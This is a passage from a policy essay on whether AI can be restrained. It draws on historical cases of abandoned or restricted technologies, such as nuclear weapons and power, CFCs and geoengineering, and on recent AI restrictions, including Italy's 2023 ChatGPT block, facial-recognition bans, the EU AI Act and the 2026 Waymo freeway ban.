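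Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offered a reply that fits Liu's case better. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. Someone who cares only about the difference their own act makes can still object that refusing to shoot would not have saved the man.

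Bernard Williams had raised another objection in 1973. In his example, a chemist named George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them that will go to a keener rival if he declines. Williams thought that a theory which simply tells George to take the job ignores people's special responsibility for their own actions. Several AI companies justify their existence with the opposite view. Amodei writes that by operating responsibly Anthropic could reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it did not exist. He may be right about his own company, but the labs can't all be more careful than the others, and, as Felstead observes, each may believe that it is and conclude that it should keep going.

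The factual claim that somebody else will do it is also seldom entirely true. When a specialist refuses a job, the employer has to raise pay to attract a replacement, and at higher pay it hires slightly fewer people. If a 1% rise in pay increases the supply of workers by *s* per cent and cuts the number employers want by *d* per cent, then each refusal lowers total employment by

$$\frac{d}{s+d}$$

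of a worker. Where specialists are plentiful, say *s* = 4 and *d* = 1, a refusal removes a fifth of a worker. Where they are scarce, with *s* = 0.5, it removes two-thirds. Liu writes software that very few people write as well, so DeepSeek could not easily have replaced him. He may have been correct that other companies would catch up in the end, but his employer would have been slower.

Even if someone else would do the work anyway, that shows only that one person's refusal is useless. It is no reason to oppose a law that would also apply to the replacement. If Liu regrets the race as much as he says, by his own reasoning he should favour such a law.

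### Building the models and using them

The few developers of the most advanced models compete worldwide, because they sell to the same customers and a government may see a foreign lead as a threat. Most uses of AI do not involve this kind of rivalry. If a court in Canada used software to decide who gets bail, a court in Belgium could refuse to do so without losing defendants, because they cannot take their cases to Canada. Similarly, a country that limits AI in its schools does not lose pupils to schools abroad. Someone else will use AI in both cases, but this does not stop a country from keeping its own rule.

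There can still be a race inside the country. Two hospitals in one city may both adopt a diagnostic tool before anyone has tested it properly, each fearing that patients will prefer the more modern one. The first table describes their situation well, and so does the second, because a national rule binds both hospitals. Compliance is also easier to verify in a hospital than in an AI laboratory. Health inspectors already visit hospitals, hospitals keep records of what their doctors relied on, and harmed patients have a reason to complain.

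Hiring is closer to the border between the two, since many employers compete abroad. Suppose a firm of 400 people pays each $50,000 a year, makes 50 hires annually, and saves $200 per hire by using software to rank applicants. A ban on the software would cost it $10,000 a year, or 0.05% of its $20 million wage bill. That is too little to make a sensible firm move to another country or to let a foreign rival undercut it noticeably. The calculation would be different for a call centre that sells its services worldwide and could replace half its staff with AI. If its government forbade the replacement, customers could buy from a company elsewhere, and the jobs the rule was meant to protect might be lost.

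Rules on local use have other limits too. A ministry can decide which software a school buys, but a pupil can open a foreign company's chatbot at home. Armed forces compete across borders, so a country may find it easy to limit facial recognition by its police and very hard to limit autonomous weapons. Over several decades, Dafoe's selection between societies could also put a country at a disadvantage if it had kept AI out of most of its economy. But a country that wants to protect patients, defendants or job applicants in the next ten years can do so without the consent of the United States or China.

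## Technologies that were restricted or abandoned

The claim that governments cannot hold back a useful technology is a claim about history, and a few clear counterexamples would refute it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, compiled a list of cases in which people had delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he drew on such cases to examine whether the world could delay or give up dangerous kinds of AI if it had to. His list had about 160 candidates by then, though he said many still needed much more analysis.

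### Maas's survey

Maas separates delays from deliberate decisions to give something up. He suggests six causes of delay:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- Investors misread the law. The English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many of them wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
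- Buyers preferred something else. Maas's example is the electric car, which sold as well as the petrol car in the United States around 1900 and then declined.
- A government limited the technology. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years.
- Officials fought among themselves, which held up India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles.
- Earlier choices drew money elsewhere. Attention and funding went to AI built on explicit symbols and rules, which may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades.

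Only the shoguns set out to hold a technology back, but the decisions to abandon something are more relevant to the inevitability argument. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

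Few people have heard of these projects, and Maas thinks this distorts their judgement. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, and those who do hear of an unbuilt weapon tend to assume that it would never have worked. Restraint therefore looks rarer than it was, just as survivorship bias makes success look common. *Technologies in Decline*, an academic collection, argues that scholars have a similar "innovation bias" towards studying how technologies rise instead of how they fall.

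This is a good reason to distrust the impression that restraint never happens. But it doesn't show how often restraint happens, because nobody has a list of all the technologies that people could have pursued. Many forgotten projects were also not worth pursuing. Maas grants that in some of his cases officials simply thought the technology was too costly or wouldn't work, and that the motives are often hard to determine.

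### Weapons that states gave up

Nuclear weapons are the most important entry on Maas's list, because few technologies give a country more power over its rivals. He writes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored the idea, 17 had launched a programme and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the 31 never got a weapon. Most of those stopped before launching a programme, while ten of the 17 that launched one succeeded, as Hughes's idea of technological momentum would predict.

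Countries gave up nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s largely by its own choice. American pressure ended South Korea's programme in the 1970s and Taiwan's in 1988, and both could rely on American military support as a partial substitute for their own bomb. Restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it, and the countries that already had large arsenals kept them.

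Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are weaker evidence against the inevitability claim. Maas lists them among the weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter, who had studied the American and Soviet programmes, gave mostly practical reasons when Kaplan interviewed them in *Death Dust*. The weapons were hard to make and maintain, and both militaries came to see chemical and nuclear weapons as more useful. The Americans chose a radioactive form of tantalum but never built a plant to make it, because plutonium for bombs had priority. The weapons were abandoned because they performed poorly, without any legal ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union later tried and failed to negotiate a treaty against them. Russia has recently shown interest in weapons that spread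 as much contamination as possible.

The dates don't support Maas's claim that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. American aircraft stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, and states signed the treaty against such methods in 1977. The treaty may have discouraged anyone from starting again. A better example of a treaty restricting a weapon early is the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which states agreed to before any army had used such lasers widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the protocol as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology in advance. The protocol didn't restrict other military lasers, so armies kept the ones they use to aim their guns.

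### Nuclear power

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has investigated what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are cases in which people could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials.

Nuclear power is the most useful of the three examples because countries with access to the same technology treated it differently. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), France turned to reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, under a plan its government announced without parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its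 reactors by 1990. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last one in 2023.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two units in Georgia, the country has completed no reactor begun after 1978. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth.

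Heninger estimated what this cost. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, and construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. American nuclear power that costs $150 per megawatt-hour would therefore cost

$$150 \times \left(0.2 + \frac{0.8}{4}\right) = 60$$

dollars at South Korean construction costs. That is less than coal, which he put at $70 to $160, and about the same as gas, at $40 to $70. He cautiously assumed that nuclear power could be $20 cheaper than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year, the country would save $16 billion a year. The larger benefits would come from cleaner air and a cooler climate. With the rates of death and emissions that AI Impacts used, and its price of $51 for the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, the yearly harm from generating 800 terawatt-hours is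 as follows.

| Source | Early deaths | Climate damage |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 20,000 | $33 billion |
| Gas | 2,400 | $20 billion |
| Nuclear | 24 | $0.1 billion |

A government can hold back a valuable technology for decades and still be wrong to do so. AI Impacts cites a study by Stephen Jarvis and colleagues, who found that closing half of Germany's reactors led to about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution, along with $3.4 billion in higher operating costs and climate damage. The country gained about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken".

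Regulation was only one reason that nuclear construction slowed. Building costs have risen since about 1970 in most countries, though by very different amounts, and American demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new plants. Cheap gas would have attracted them even if reactors had cost what they do in South Korea. Italy and Germany, by contrast, closed working plants because of political decisions, not poor economics.

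Italy's ban moved nuclear generation abroad. The country became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026). Voters rejected a return to nuclear power again in 2011, by 94%. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that lets the government write rules for new reactors but authorises no construction. A supporter of the inevitability argument can say that Italy eventually gave in, but the restriction lasted almost forty years, and no new reactor can be running for years yet. The American government has also changed course, with presidential orders to speed up licensing and add 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank.

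### Geoengineering

Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

Opposition from scientists and campaigners, more than any law, has held back the research needed before solar geoengineering could be used. Before 2006 researchers published only one or two papers a year on it, because their colleagues regarded it as taboo. Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. Most climate scientists opposed them, which made funding scarce, and environmental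 groups campaigned against the few proposed. In 2021 a Harvard team dropped a test flight over northern Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Sámi, the region's indigenous people. AI Impacts points out that opponents say nobody has shown the technique to be safe, while their opposition prevents the research that could show it.

Most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to other countries, so a single country has less incentive to use it than the worldwide estimates of trillions of dollars suggest. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year, a hundredth of the lowest worldwide estimate, and would be blamed for any drought that followed. The benefit also depends on the technique working. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than forty experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely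 unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous.

Geoengineering has been delayed at an early stage, but the delay may be ending. People increasingly present it as an emergency remedy, according to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons over Mexico without asking permission, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Mexico's government announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

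### Deliberate infection in vaccine trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. Such a trial needs far fewer people than an ordinary one and can show sooner whether the vaccine works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people urged vaccine makers to use the method. But researchers in Britain did not infect the first volunteers until about a year after the pandemic began, when several vaccines had won approval.

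AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss from not using challenge trials at $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. These wide ranges reflect great uncertainty. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study finding that the trials could have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Both the low and high estimates work out to 720,000 years of life per month, so the difference between them depends only on how much sooner approval could have come.

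AI Impacts blames the incentives of the review boards that must approve research on people. People blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not if patients die because it refused one. Researchers also remember past abuses, such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

Researchers have used human challenge trials increasingly often, and more than 15,000 people have taken part since 1980, according to *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023). This record doesn't support Heninger's claim, made elsewhere, that regulation has almost eliminated such trials. A review of 187 studies with more than 10,000 volunteers found 23 serious medical problems caused by the infections, and no deaths. Ethical rules have changed how researchers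 run these trials, and developers of vaccines against cholera, typhoid and malaria have used them.

Abo and colleagues also doubt that challenge trials would have transformed the response to COVID-19. Ordinary trials went quickly because the virus was so widespread that volunteers soon caught it. Challenge trials usually test young, healthy adults with mild infections, and a vaccine can do worse in other people. One flu vaccine seemed 60% effective in a challenge trial with 22 volunteers and only 2% effective in a later one with 118. Developers had meanwhile stopped a large field trial of the vaccine because it had no realistic chance of success. Vaccine companies also had little to gain from finishing two months earlier, since they could sell every dose they made anyway. Some people probably died because of this caution, but the benefit researchers gave up was less certain than with nuclear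 power.

### The worldwide phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every country eventually ratified it. Peter Josty's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* (2025), an essay for a Canadian centre that studies innovation, calls the protocol one of the most successful treaties in history because the ozone layer has recovered significantly. CFCs were useful, profitable and already in wide use, so the protocol is a clear counterexample to the claim that governments cannot hold back such a technology.

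Several features made it work:

1. The first version asked industrial countries only to halve their use, over about a decade. Governments tightened this to a complete phase-out once scientists had learned more and industry had found alternatives.
2. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers.
3. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to help them change over.
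4. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements.

The trade restrictions worked like the fine in the game between two developers, because they made it costly to stay out of the treaty while others complied. The replacements mattered just as much, because they let people keep their refrigerators. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international AI body and cites the treaty as a model, notes that industry shifted to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well.

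Some producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018, scientists measuring the air thousands of kilometres from the factories reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

### Bans that failed or did not last

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret, as Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The convention had no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. Heninger still counts the restriction of biological weapons as a partial success, because no country now admits to having a programme. Anyone who relies on this example has to accept that secret programmes may exist.

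American regulators partly reversed a milder restriction on genetic tests. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop selling tests of health risks directly to the public. In 2017 it allowed the company to report on a limited number of conditions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists these tests among technologies that people chose not to deploy, alongside human cloning and biological weapons. But 23andMe kept selling ancestry tests throughout, so the restriction delayed one use of the technology for about four years.

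Private resistance to a technology has usually been less effective than government resistance. Josty contrasts Britain's Luddites, textile workers who fought new machinery in the early nineteenth century and lost, with Japan's shoguns, who restricted firearms to protect the position of the samurai. The firearm restrictions, like the shoguns' limits on foreign trade, lasted while no strong rival threatened Japan.

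### Rules or a poor product

A sceptic can answer nearly all of these examples by saying that the technology was not good enough. That explanation fits radiological weapons, but not CFCs or the working reactors that Germany closed.

The electric car is the disputed case. Maas says that it lost ground partly because Americans came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this very implausible and suspected that batteries could not keep up with petrol engines. Another reader replied that taste and engineering are hard to separate, because buyers saw electric cars as feminine partly for their short trips and lack of a hand crank, and more demand might have paid for better batteries sooner. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the energy batteries can store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone,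 and asked that reader to quantify the lost sales in the same way. His argument about the main cause is stronger, since petrol holds several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of 1900 and keeps a large advantage even in an inefficient engine. No government was trying to stop the electric car, so its decline is not evidence about whether governments can stop a technology.

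Nuclear power is harder to classify, because a rule can cause the poor economics that people later blame. Most manufactured things get cheaper as producers gain experience. If the cost falls by a fraction *r* each time total output doubles, then after *x* units it is

$$C(x) = C_1\, x^{\log_2(1-r)}$$

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Suppose that the first reactor costs 100, each doubling cuts the cost by 10%, and a rival source of power costs 70. After sixteen reactors the cost has fallen to about 66 and nuclear power wins. If strict rules stop construction after two, the cost stays at 90. An economist who looks at the prices thirty years later will find that reactors were too expensive, which is true, though they were expensive because of the rules. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened from about 1970, when the cost of reactors stopped falling. The same rule could also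 be harmless. If each doubling saved only 2%, reactors would need more than 17 doublings to reach 70, and no plausible amount of building would have rescued them.

There is the same disagreement about slow technological progress in general. According to Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, the investor Peter Thiel blames societies for choosing safety and regulation over ambition, while the energy scholar Vaclav Smil thinks that very fast progress was the exception and that slower progress is a return to normal. Thiel's view fits the American reactor industry better than it fits the electric car. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation can't stop a useful technology, since he thinks regulation has done so.

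### Whether these cases apply to AI

Maas and AI Impacts both doubt that the lessons carry over easily to AI. Maas noticed that states and companies tended to hold back unilaterally when a technology needed a long and uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent in AI. A company trying to build a far more capable model can sell each version as it goes. A reader who replied to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argued that a developer can train and release a system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, while a nuclear plant takes far longer to pay for itself. Legislators who restrict AI will therefore face more companies already making money from it.

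AI differs most from the three AI Impacts cases in who gets the money. Cleaner air and a cooler planet benefit everyone a little, so no company had much reason to fight for them, whereas AI developers can charge their customers directly. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the gains.

AI development is also harder to detect. A nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a new model may look just like one updating a search engine. Scientists could detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, but inspectors can't find a secret training run that way. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could not sustain a slowdown without monitoring chips and verifying each other's compliance, though it accepts that laws based on liability or company reports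 may not need such comprehensive monitoring.

Heninger is more hopeful. He thinks people underestimate how far rules in one country can slow a field everywhere, because a few cities in a few countries produce most new ideas and researchers don't simply move when regulation closes their laboratories. Even the newest Chinese reactors use designs that Americans and Germans tested in the 1960s. Because copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, restrictions work best before it exists. He adds that at several stages of AI's supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, which would make them easier to regulate. His evidence comes mostly from pauses of about fifty years and offers little support for claims about longer ones. AI research has also spread more widely than reactor design did, and people can do much of it remotely.

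The treaties offer mixed guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear and biological weapons, and the income lost by limiting AI to the cost of environmental rules. Negotiators would have to overcome the difficulties of both weapons and environmental treaties. AI companies also lack a replacement product to sell, which CFC makers had.

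How effective a restriction needs to be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the concern is nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents half of the plants prevents about half of the harm. AI Impacts warns that a single very powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban that stopped nine out of ten developers could still fail completely. Most harms from the everyday use of AI are more like nuclear waste. If a country forbids hospitals to use untested diagnostic software and a tenth of them use it anyway, patients at the rest are still safer.

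## What restrictions on AI have done so far

Reactors and refrigerants are only indirect evidence about AI, but by late 2026 governments had restricted AI itself often enough to test the second step of the inevitability argument, that rules cannot change what will happen. Hardly any of these restrictions were meant to stop people from using AI altogether. They mostly changed when, where, or in what form people could use it, so opponents and supporters of regulation can both feel vindicated by the same case.

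### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The first well-studied case is Italy's, which lasted about four weeks in the spring of 2023. At the end of March, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A data breach had disclosed the payment details and conversations of some subscribers, 1.2% of them according to iubenda, a company that sells privacy compliance tools. The order also relied heavily on OpenAI's failure to check ages, since OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. Clifford Chance (2023), a law firm, pointed out that the order was provisional and did not forbid ChatGPT as such. But a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI cut off access from Italy.

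In mid-April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, published its terms for lifting the ban on ChatGPT (*ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used people's data, respect their rights over it and establish a legal basis for training on it. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after four weeks, with a new privacy notice and a form that let users across Europe object to the use of their personal data in training. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, an academic paper, calls the ban a flawed attempt by officials who ignored what is distinctive about the technology. Even so, within a month one national regulator had obtained small changes that OpenAI had not made by itself.

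The block also gave economists a natural experiment, because it hit one country suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how people there were working. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{after}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

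If a holiday reduced output elsewhere by 4% and Italian output fell by 10%, the method attributes the 6-percentage-point difference to the block.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's block on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Before the block, Italians and the others published finished versions of their software at similar rates through the working day. In the first two business days after the block began, Italian output fell by about 50%, then recovered. The block had almost no effect on activities ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the recovery to users getting around the block, since interest in tools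 for doing so had risen.

A fall of half is hard to believe. Even if half of the programmers had relied on ChatGPT that early, all of them would have had to stop work completely. With only two days of data, the result could also be largely due to chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), looked at more than 36,000 users and found instead that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal week by week, and measures the effects of lifting the block as well as imposing it. It estimates that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by 6.4%, which is the most plausible result of the three.

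All three studies probably understate what programmers would lose under a real ban on AI. The order didn't affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and anyone determined to reach ChatGPT could.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's block on ChatGPT, shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed companies by around 9%. Small and new companies did about 7% worse than large, established ones, according to *A cautionary tale* (2023), a summary from WashU Olin, Bertomeu's business school. Bertomeu and colleagues concluded that generative AI helps small firms narrow the gap with bigger rivals, which would mean that a ban favors the bigger firms.

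A 9% fall in a company's value is too large for a month without a chatbot to explain. If investors value a company at fifteen times its yearly profit, 9% of its value is about sixteen months of profit. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or more Italian rules, or the exposed companies may have had other troubles that month.

The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, has a better design. It compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who followed the same company, so that news about the company affected both groups. Using software that detects AI-written text, the study found that the Italians used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Detectors make mistakes, but they should make them about equally often for both groups. The block therefore reduced AI use even though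 it was short and easy to evade, and the analysts had strong reasons to evade it.

### Police face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. More than a dozen other cities followed. These laws restrict city departments, but shops, federal agents and neighbouring police forces can still buy and use the software.

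The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. Officers in both cities had got around the bans, but these are small numbers for big-city police over several years. The New Orleans case is worse for supporters of bans. The city banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it for serious crimes in 2022. The Post reported that its officers then received live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not permit. Virginia passed a near-ban on local police use in 2021 and replaced it with conditions a year later.

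Conditions on how AI is used can matter as much as bans. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after software wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. They still use the software, but a false match is now less likely to lead to an arrest.

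Such limits can do harm. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues studied 268 American cities and found in 2024 that those whose police used face recognition had lower rates of homicide and serious violence afterwards. If the software caused the difference, some bans have led to more deaths. But the cities that bought it early may also have been doing other things that reduce crime, such as hiring more detectives, and a statistical comparison can't entirely rule that out.

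### The European Union's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans on some uses of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. It prohibits using AI to score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, to predict crimes from personality profiles alone, or to build face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans systems that read emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

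It is hard to say what these bans have changed, because few European companies were openly selling social scores before them. The ban on emotion reading probably affects more real products, since some call centres had bought software to monitor their staff's mood. Police may still identify faces in live video of public places to find a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, with a judge's approval, and may search recorded footage under milder rules. The law therefore depends a good deal on national governments. Six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at forbidden events, a measure aimed at Pride marches. Critics said this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police run the search.

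A European rule can move an activity without ending it, as happened with Clearview AI, an American company that built its face database from photographs on the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it tens of millions of euros before the AI Act's bans applied. Clearview said it had no business in the EU, disputed the regulators' jurisdiction, and went on selling to American police.

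The act's broader duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal left the existing bans in place. An opponent of regulation can reasonably say that European officials wrote the rules before anyone knew how to follow them.

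European rules have also delayed products that regulators did not intend to ban. Meta first offered its assistant to Americans in September 2023 and to most of the EU only in March 2025, after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Europeans could use ChatGPT and other chatbots in the meantime. In 2024 Meta also withheld new image-handling models from European customers, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

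### Driverless cars on Californian freeways

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to get past police holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*, and will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

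Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market where they used them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It had already paused freeway rides once that year. Service on city streets changed little. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week there.

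The same article describes the best argument against the order, which is that it may make some trips more dangerous. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. A passenger who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may take a taxi with a human driver instead, which would be more dangerous if the 82% holds there. But Waymo drove most of those miles on city streets, so the average is weak evidence about freeways, and even weaker evidence about the risk to road crews when a car enters their work zone. A regulator who limits the order to the place where the fault occurs, and lifts it once the company has fixed the fault, also gives up much less of any safety benefit than one who bans the cars.

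### Local opposition to data centres

Many Americans have tried to stop the construction of data centres. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause it. In July, New York became the first state to do so. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul suspended certain environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions for some uses such as medical care and education. The suspension lasts until the state finishes studying how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Quartz (2026) reported that it would last no more than a year, but the order contains no deadline. Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill in April.

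By 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres and had chosen tighter control in 46 of them (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). On 9 November, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause on data centres to June 2027. Some places now act before anyone has proposed a data centre, to gain time to write rules (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

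Estimates of how much this has slowed construction depend on the method of counting. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed that many projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction, checked projects one by one and got a much smaller figure. Its October result, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, was that only 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with a pause were likely to be late. By comparison, 38 gigawatts were due to open in 2027. The other projects in those areas had legal protection, lay outside the affected site, or would not need the suspended permit until the pause had ended.

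The larger of the two counts includes projects stopped or delayed by any kind of opposition, such as a lawsuit or a hostile zoning vote, and it treats a short delay like a cancellation. A developer who loses in one county can also apply in the next. The smaller count covers only formal pauses, and its makers sell to people who build and finance data centres. Both counts are compatible with the view that a town can keep a data centre out, and that this has had little effect so far on the country's computing capacity. Keeping one out has no direct effect on AI use in the town, because people in Edmond can use a chatbot just as well when it runs in another state.

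A statewide freeze is harder to escape. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that Texas, which accounts for close to 30% of the American capacity due in 2028, stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres on 21 September. They thought developers could absorb the delay if permits resumed in December, but a freeze that lasted until the legislature passed new rules would run five to nine months longer. Roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the biggest states was already under construction and fairly safe. As with Hughes's electricity grids, the restriction has the most effect on projects that nobody has started to build.

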